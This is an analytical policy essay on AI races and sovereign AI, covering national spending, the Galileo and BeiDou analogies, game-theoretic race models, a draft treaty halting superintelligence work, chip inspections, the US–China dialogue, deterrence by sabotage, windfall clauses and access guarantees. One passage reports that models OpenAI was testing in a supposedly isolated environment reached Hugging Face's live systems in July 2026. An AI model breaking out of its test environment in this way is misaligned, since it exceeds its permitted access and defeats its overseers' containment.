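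These complaints are mostly about dependence, so they point to fear more than to national pride. The funding record does not show that the directive caused a new burst of spending, since the best-known programmes in these places all came before it.

| | Programme | Announced | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years for chips, models and training | March 2024 | Approved public budget |
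| Canada | C$2 billion over five years for computing power | April 2024 | Public budget |
| France | €109 billion, mainly for data centres | February 2025 | Mostly private and foreign promises |
| European Union | €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres | February 2025 | Target for public and private money |
| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | June 2025 | Public budget |

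The largest figures are the least firm, because a government can announce a target for private investment without committing much of its own money. Most governments had set their 2026 budgets before June, so the next round of budgets will be a better test of how seriously they took the directive.

Much of this spending also leaves the buyer dependent on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70 per cent of projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but its data centres use American chips, and it had to accept American conditions that limit its work with China. A state that buys such a data centre depends on foreign chips instead of a foreign model. That still helps in an emergency, because installed chips keep working, while a supplier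 can stop a service at once.

### What sovereign AI could deliver

A government can afford sovereign AI if it wants only to keep essential services running during a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. A secure national facility to run such models for ministries, hospitals and power companies would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year for people who can test and adapt the models. The state could then keep sorting documents, checking code and monitoring its networks, though with a weaker model than the best.

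Matching the best models costs far more, and the spending has to be repeated. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a single leading model in late 2027 is projected to cost $1 billion to $3 billion. The European Union's planned data centres would hold about 100,000 chips each, compared with about 550,000 in Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in the United States.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite two trends that make matching an older AI model much cheaper than building a leading one. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, while better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If a model costs $200 million to train today, a state could match it in two years for about $25 million, an eighth as much, even if chips did not improve. A new leading model would by then cost about $1.15 billion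 ($200 million × 2.4²), more than 40 times the price of matching the old one.

Whether an old model is enough depends on the motive for having it. It gives a government most of the protection it wants against losing basic services, but it helps less against an attacker with the newest model. It also offers little to a country that wants the pride of leading the field or wants to build an industry that can sell its models abroad.

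### Galileo and BeiDou

Satellite navigation shows that allies will go to great lengths to duplicate something they already get free. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and let civilians use it. Until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could make users' positions wrong by as much as 100 metres. It could still deny the signal after that.

The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, citing Europe's dependence on a foreign military system and the chance to create a new industry. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to allied defence ministers to object, partly because an enemy might use Galileo's signals in a war. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without such projects Europe would become a technological vassal of the United States. In March 2002 European transport ministers released €450 million for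 Galileo's development.

The economic case for Galileo proved weaker than the political one. Companies were supposed to pay much of the cost in return for the revenue, but that plan collapsed in 2007, largely because they saw little profit in competing with a free American signal. European governments then paid for everything, and they carried on even after the United States had stopped blurring its signal and announced, in 2007, that its next satellites would not be able to blur it. This suggests the Europeans cared more about control than accuracy, though aerospace companies and the regions where they employed people also wanted the contracts. Galileo began service in December 2016 and had cost roughly €10 billion by 2020.

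China's reasons are harder to establish. A retired Chinese colonel said in 2009 that the army lost track of two missiles during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis because the United States had interfered with GPS. He said this humiliation led China to build BeiDou. Nobody has independently confirmed his story. China had already approved its first navigation satellites in 1994, so the incident could have sped up the programme but did not start it.

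Europe's refusal to give China full access to Galileo may also have mattered. China joined the project as a partner in 2003 and promised €200 million, but the Europeans excluded it from the encrypted service for governments and gave it a smaller role than it had expected. By the end of 2006, China had announced that it would expand BeiDou beyond its own region, and it completed a worldwide system in 2020.

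Galileo and BeiDou were also easier to justify than a national frontier model would be. A navigation satellite lasts ten years or more, while a leading AI model can fall behind within a year. Ordinary phones combine signals from several navigation systems to get a more accurate position, so Galileo and BeiDou were useful even though nobody cut off GPS. A second-best AI model adds less for people who can still use the best one.

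Allies that lose access to a system do not always build their own. Britain helped pay for Galileo, but after leaving the European Union it could no longer help develop the encrypted service or count on using it for military purposes. In 2018 the government set aside £92 million to plan a British system, which was estimated to cost as much as £5 billion to build. It cancelled the project in September 2020 and kept using GPS.

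## 2016 to 2026: Proposals to weaken the motives for pursuing advanced AI

Chip controls and withheld models make advanced AI harder to get. For about a decade, researchers and a few governments have also looked for ways to make states and firms less anxious to get it first. Many of the proposals adapt Cold War nuclear measures. They differ on whether developers should continue under common rules or stop.

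### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in a journal in 2016, gave a simple account of why rivals might take a risk that none of them wants. Much subsequent work builds on it.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which is how fast it could build a very powerful AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a safety effort, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team gets 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds safely, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

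Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1 and 0.7, both know it, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes full precautions, its score is 0. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, which would be worth almost 0.7 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, but only to 0.6. The follower would then have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win. That would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6). The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting that far, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

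The leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the same two teams would face a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and with an enmity of 0.3 they would face none. Enmity covers everything a team loses when a rival wins, including safety, income and pride, so most proposals for calming a race are ways of lowering it.

Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2.

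| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the risk falls when there is less enmity, when there are fewer teams, and when skill matters more than cutting corners, which the model represents as a wider range of capabilities. Surprisingly, knowledge of teams' capabilities can raise the risk, because a team that sees a rival close behind has an added reason to cut corners. This does not always hold, even in the model. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they know everyone's.

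Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised the result by allowing for luck, so that the highest score no longer always wins. They added decisiveness, a measure of how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.3, a team wins 57 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 86 per cent at 6 and almost always at 20. States that can see each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so openness is safer on balance. In one of their worked cases, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only above a decisiveness of about 6.

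Their historical cases include Sputnik, which revealed a narrow gap and set off a race, and South Africa's secret bomb programme, which set off none. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because South Africa's neighbours could not have joined a nuclear race even if they had known about the programme. Nobody can measure in advance how decisive an AI race would be, so governments cannot use the models to decide whether to reveal what their developers can do.

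The model suggests that AI races are more dangerous than the two-team example implies. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take less care when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Several companies already test powerful AI models at the same time.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links a player's position in a short, simplified race to unsafe choices. However, the researchers found this link in an exploratory analysis they had not preregistered, and every version of the game had a rival, so they could not test what happens without one.

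### Verification as reassurance

A government that fears a rival's secret project may start one of its own. Inspections could prevent this by showing each side that the other is keeping to an agreed limit. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

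Their inspectors would mainly look for chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Under the treaty, governments would find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory and bring large groups of them into monitored buildings. Inspectors would need continuing physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips themselves.

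The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored building. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors could therefore ignore small owners and concentrate on finding hidden data centres.

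Better training methods would gradually weaken such a limit. At the pace of improvement that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a permitted model could in two years match one that today needs eight times the limit. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better methods and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This restriction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because ideas don't need buildings or a power supply.

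Inspections could also reveal who is ahead, which might make a close race worse. One answer is to show inspectors as little as possible. Belfield describes a proposal to send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge that they can answer in time only if they are idle. Inspectors would learn whether a chip was busy but not what it was computing.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could both believe they would win a war. A chip count would give them one rough figure to agree on. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of competition over a dangerous technology, finds that transparency and trust reinforce each other under some conditions and replace each other under others. Inspections may therefore do little between governments that don't trust each other at all.

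### The US–China dialogue

So far the two governments have agreed to much less than inspections. After Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November Bessent said that both sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command (Head Topics, 2026, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*).

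The incident channel addresses the fear that an accident might look like an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing in what it believed was an isolated environment got into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If the models had reached a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had trouble telling that it was an accident. A warning from Washington would help only if Beijing believed it, so the channel would be most useful if both sides had already used it honestly for small incidents.

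Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency as saying that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than either account, but the official remarks quoted elsewhere do not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails".

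This widens the commitment Xi and President Biden made in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As Bessent describes it, the new agreement is a principle, and outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a human had made a particular military decision. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

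The main objection to the dialogue is that American policy contradicts it. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Washington was offering to reduce one Chinese fear while increasing another. However, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while CoCom was blocking exports, so talks on shared dangers can survive an economic conflict. Such talks are less likely to persuade China to stop building its own chips.

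### An agreed halt

The draft treaty would go further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned work towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers knew how to make it safe. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, another developer would catch up in perhaps two years.

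*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to accept a halt to advanced AI development. In its model, governments choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe would harm the winner as well as the loser, so even a selfish government has a reason to avoid it.

The governments most confident of winning a race to advanced AI would be the hardest to persuade to halt, as an invented example shows. Suppose a halt is worth 0, winning the race 100, losing it −100 and a catastrophe −300, and that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a state with an even chance of winning expects to gain nothing on average, so the risk of catastrophe brings the expected value of racing to −45 and the state prefers the halt. A state with a 70 per cent chance of winning expects 0.85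 × (70 − 30) − 0.15 × 300 = −11, so it also prefers the halt. A state that is 90 per cent sure of winning expects 0.85 × (90 − 10) − 45 = +23 and would rather race.

If everyone else stops, the state with a 70 per cent chance of winning would be almost certain to win by continuing in secret, which would be worth 85 − 45 = +40. It would therefore be tempted to cheat even though it would prefer a halt to an open race. An agreement needs inspections even if every government wants it.

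The risk of catastrophe is the least well-supported number in any such calculation. Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, but these estimates are opinions. If the risk were only 1 per cent, the state with a 70 per cent chance of winning would race too, and only the one with an even chance would still prefer the halt. *Racing to Ruin* adds that even a severe danger gives competitors a reason to stop only if it grows as they advance. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They wrote it so that governments would have a text ready if a crisis changed their minds.

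### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without their consent. They argued that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate it with AI, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought it already described the relationship between the great powers. The threat of sabotage makes a bid for dominance less likely to succeed, and so less worthwhile. A government that knows it can stop its rivals also has less reason to race them.

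The same threat of sabotage may also increase fear, because a data centre training a superintelligence looks much like one running office software. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units if a rival's project succeeded and made the rival dominant, and expects sabotage to bring losses of 50 through risk and retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever the state thinks the chance of that success is above 5 per cent, so it would often attack projects that were probably harmless. The owner of a harmless data centre would therefore have reason to hide it, protect it and finish its work quickly, all of which would look suspicious.

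Sabotage can delay a project but also make its owner want the technology more. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had supplied. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the raid turned a hesitant programme into a determined secret effort to build a bomb.

Hendrycks and his co-authors foresaw some of this. They wanted governments to make clear what would provoke each step of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what the centres were doing. But deterrence then depends on verification, and states that can check on one another have less need to threaten sabotage. Threatening sabotage is more useful as a way to punish breaches of an agreement than as a substitute for one.

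### Sharing the gains

Even a country that feels safe may want its own AI because it expects foreigners to keep most of the profits. Benefit sharing would give it part of the gains without a programme of its own. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Nobody enforces the pact, so it lasts only while both sides prefer it to racing. When the prize for being first is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. One likely reason is that a close follower has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

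Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would check how countries regulate their developers and also promote research and shared benefits. As an incentive, a related Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and faces the same objection, that the reward helps the recipient do what the agreement is meant to prevent. Chips are safer to share than nuclear knowledge in one way, because they go out of date in a few years and the supplier can withhold the next generation. But withholding them works only if the supplier has a near-monopoly. If China learns to make competitive chips, countries that dislike the conditions will be able to buy from China instead.

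In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits they later make. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to the race model and found that it could make development safer as well as fairer, because companies have less to lose by falling behind if the winner must share its profits.

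In the earlier example, the gap was 0.3, enmity was 0.5 and the leader's safety was 0.6. Suppose both teams pledge half the prize to good causes, and each values money given away at 80 per cent of money it keeps. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, effective enmity falls to about 0.28, which is smaller than the gap, so the leader can take full precautions. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.65.

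This result depends heavily on the teams valuing donated money at 80 per cent. If they value it at only 20 per cent, safety rises to just 0.72 and their payoffs fall to 0.43 and 0.25, lower than without the clause, so neither would sign. A company with ordinary shareholders is probably closer to this case. However, Bova and colleagues find that signing benefits companies more often when the race is more dangerous. They also suggest that the promise should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company has to go first.

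A company that won such a prize might also become powerful enough to ignore the courts, or it could change its mind long before then. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised any returns above its investors' caps to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it removed the caps and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent. The non-profit may do well from this, but a promise that the company could renegotiate before any windfall arrived would not reassure a competitor.

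The windfall clause would also offer little to a foreign government, because the company or its trustees would decide who got the money. Selling access to a model is simpler and covers its own costs. A firm that can buy good answers from a leading model has less need to steal it, though the distillation dispute shows that every answer sold can help train a competitor's model.

### Guaranteeing access

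A customer also has to worry about losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own frontier developers seek standing assurances like those governments use for energy and arms supplies. A producer would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies first, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it broke these commitments. They also want producers to keep serving allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to cyber incidents, even when they cut off everyone else.

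Such a promise is hard to believe because a government can easily make it in quiet times but would find it hard to keep in a crisis. The June 2026 directive took effect within days, left foreign customers with no contractual remedy and overrode the company's interest in keeping them. The government can rewrite its export rules, and the next president may not feel bound by this one's assurances. Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that the directive was an aberration, since access soon returned, by arguing that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown that it works.

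A penalty would make the promise more credible, within limits. Suppose cutting off allies is worth 20 to a producer when it is only the quickest way to deal with a doubtful model, and 500 in a real emergency. If the penalty is 50, the producer will consult its allies in the first case and cut them off in the second. The penalty cannot ensure uninterrupted service, but it can prevent hasty cutoffs, which damage trust needlessly.

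Allies can also impose the penalty by withholding what they control. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries use strengths such as the Dutch lithography industry and Taiwan's chip factories when they negotiate for access. This may work for a few countries with something vital to withhold, but it means threatening an ally with the same kind of denial that the guarantee is supposed to prevent.

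A reserve that the producer cannot take back would reassure customers more than a promise. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept such a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose nuclear fuel supply has failed and who cannot buy fuel elsewhere. It is hard to tell whether this has dissuaded anyone from building an enrichment plant. The AI equivalent would be a capable model stored in the customer's country, with enough chips to run it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. A producer would fear theft or misuse of a stored model, so it would probably offer an older one.

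Many countries may prefer open-weight Chinese models as their reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this option has political risks too. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 start-up founders and member companies asked the government to preserve access. If the United States also pressed its allies to avoid Chinese models, it could control both their main supply and their reserve.

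### Joint ownership and national pride

A guarantee makes a customer safer, but the customer still depends on its supplier. De Gaulle turned down American missiles partly because he wanted France to decide its own defence, and a government that feels the same way about AI may want a vote on how others develop it. Several proposals would therefore have countries own advanced AI jointly.

In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought suggested that a coalition led by the United States could govern AGI in a similar way to Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964, with an American company holding about 61 per cent. The permanent agreement of 1973 based each member's share on its use of the network and allowed no member more than 40 per cent of the votes. Under their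 proposal for AGI, allies would gain a share of the benefits and some influence, while the United States would keep enough control to have a reason to join.

Others prefer the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote regardless of how much it pays. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for a "CERN for AI" in 2025. Equal votes do more to satisfy the pride of small members, but the United States would probably not accept them for a technology in which it already leads.

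If prestige depends on what everyone can see, a country will take less pride in owning a share of a fund than in hosting a laboratory or building part of a famous machine. The partners in the International Space Station each built recognisable parts of it and sent their own astronauts. An AI project could similarly spread its data centres and research teams among its members and credit their work publicly. But this would cost more than putting everything in one place and make secrets harder to protect.

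Joint ownership of Intelsat gave its European members shares and votes, but it did not end their wish for independence in space, because they still had to ask the United States for launches. In the early 1970s the United States, protecting Intelsat, would launch two Franco-German satellites only if their owners agreed not to use them commercially. The condition strengthened the French case for a European rocket, which became Ariane.

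Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies to train frontier models. He thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by single companies or countries. It would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining allied projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. The partnership would reduce the number of teams in the race, but it could also convince China that its rivals had started a joint crash programme. China's exclusion from the International Space Station shows how little such a partnership might restrain it. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with China without special permission, and China completed its own station in 2022. Beijing had been planning one since 1992, but the ban removed a reason to abandon the plan.

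### Two packages compared

Belfield's four institutions are domestic regulation, the international agency, the chips agreement and the allied project. The draft treaty includes some of the same mechanisms but has a very different purpose.

| | Belfield's four institutions | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Develop frontier AI safely and share the benefits | Prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe |
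| Limit on training | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ operations | Ban above 10²⁴, monitoring above 10²² |
| First members | The United States and its allies | The United States and China |
| Reward for joining | Advanced chips and a place in the joint project | Protection from a rival's superintelligence, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| Pressure on outsiders | No advanced chips | Export controls, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of their projects |
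| Main motives addressed | Economic exclusion and allies' pride | Fear |

The treaty's ban would start at a hundredth of the computing that triggers scrutiny in Belfield's scheme, and at about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022.

Most American allies would probably join Belfield's institutions, because they need the chips and few of their companies train frontier models. India and the Gulf states might join for the same reason but resent having to earn a certificate that the United States had in effect written for itself. China would have little reason to join, since the scheme builds on export controls aimed at it and leaves agreements with adversaries until last. A member might defect once it had enough chips to manage without new ones, and the United States could defect by cutting off chips over an unrelated dispute. Belfield also assumes that leading models will keep needing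 enormous amounts of computing. If they don't, chips will lose much of their value as a reward.

Countries with no hope of winning a race to superintelligence have the most to gain from the treaty, because the race endangers them too. China has mixed incentives. A halt would end a race in which it is behind and short of chips, but would also keep it behind and let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The United States would have to give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. American AI companies would lobby against a ban on the progress that their investors have paid for. A government that thought it was about to win, or that did not believe in the danger, would be the most likely to defect.

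The treaty deals directly with the rivalry that drives the race, while Belfield's scheme could start without China but might make the rivalry worse. Both need a reliable record of where advanced chips are, and governments could start one as a first step without deciding whether they eventually want to regulate frontier AI or stop it.

By December 2026, governments had adopted only the mildest of these measures. The United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, a dialogue and a principle of human control in military decisions. The European Union had rules for the most capable models, and British and American government testers had jointly examined a Chinese model. The United States was also promoting export packages of chips, cloud services and models, which widen paid access but do not guarantee it.

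The international agency, the chips agreement, the halt and a binding access guarantee all remained proposals. No government had publicly adopted a policy of sabotaging rivals' AI projects, and the leading developers had not signed a common windfall clause. The closest arrangement to joint ownership was the European Union's plan for shared AI data centres, which would run on imported chips.
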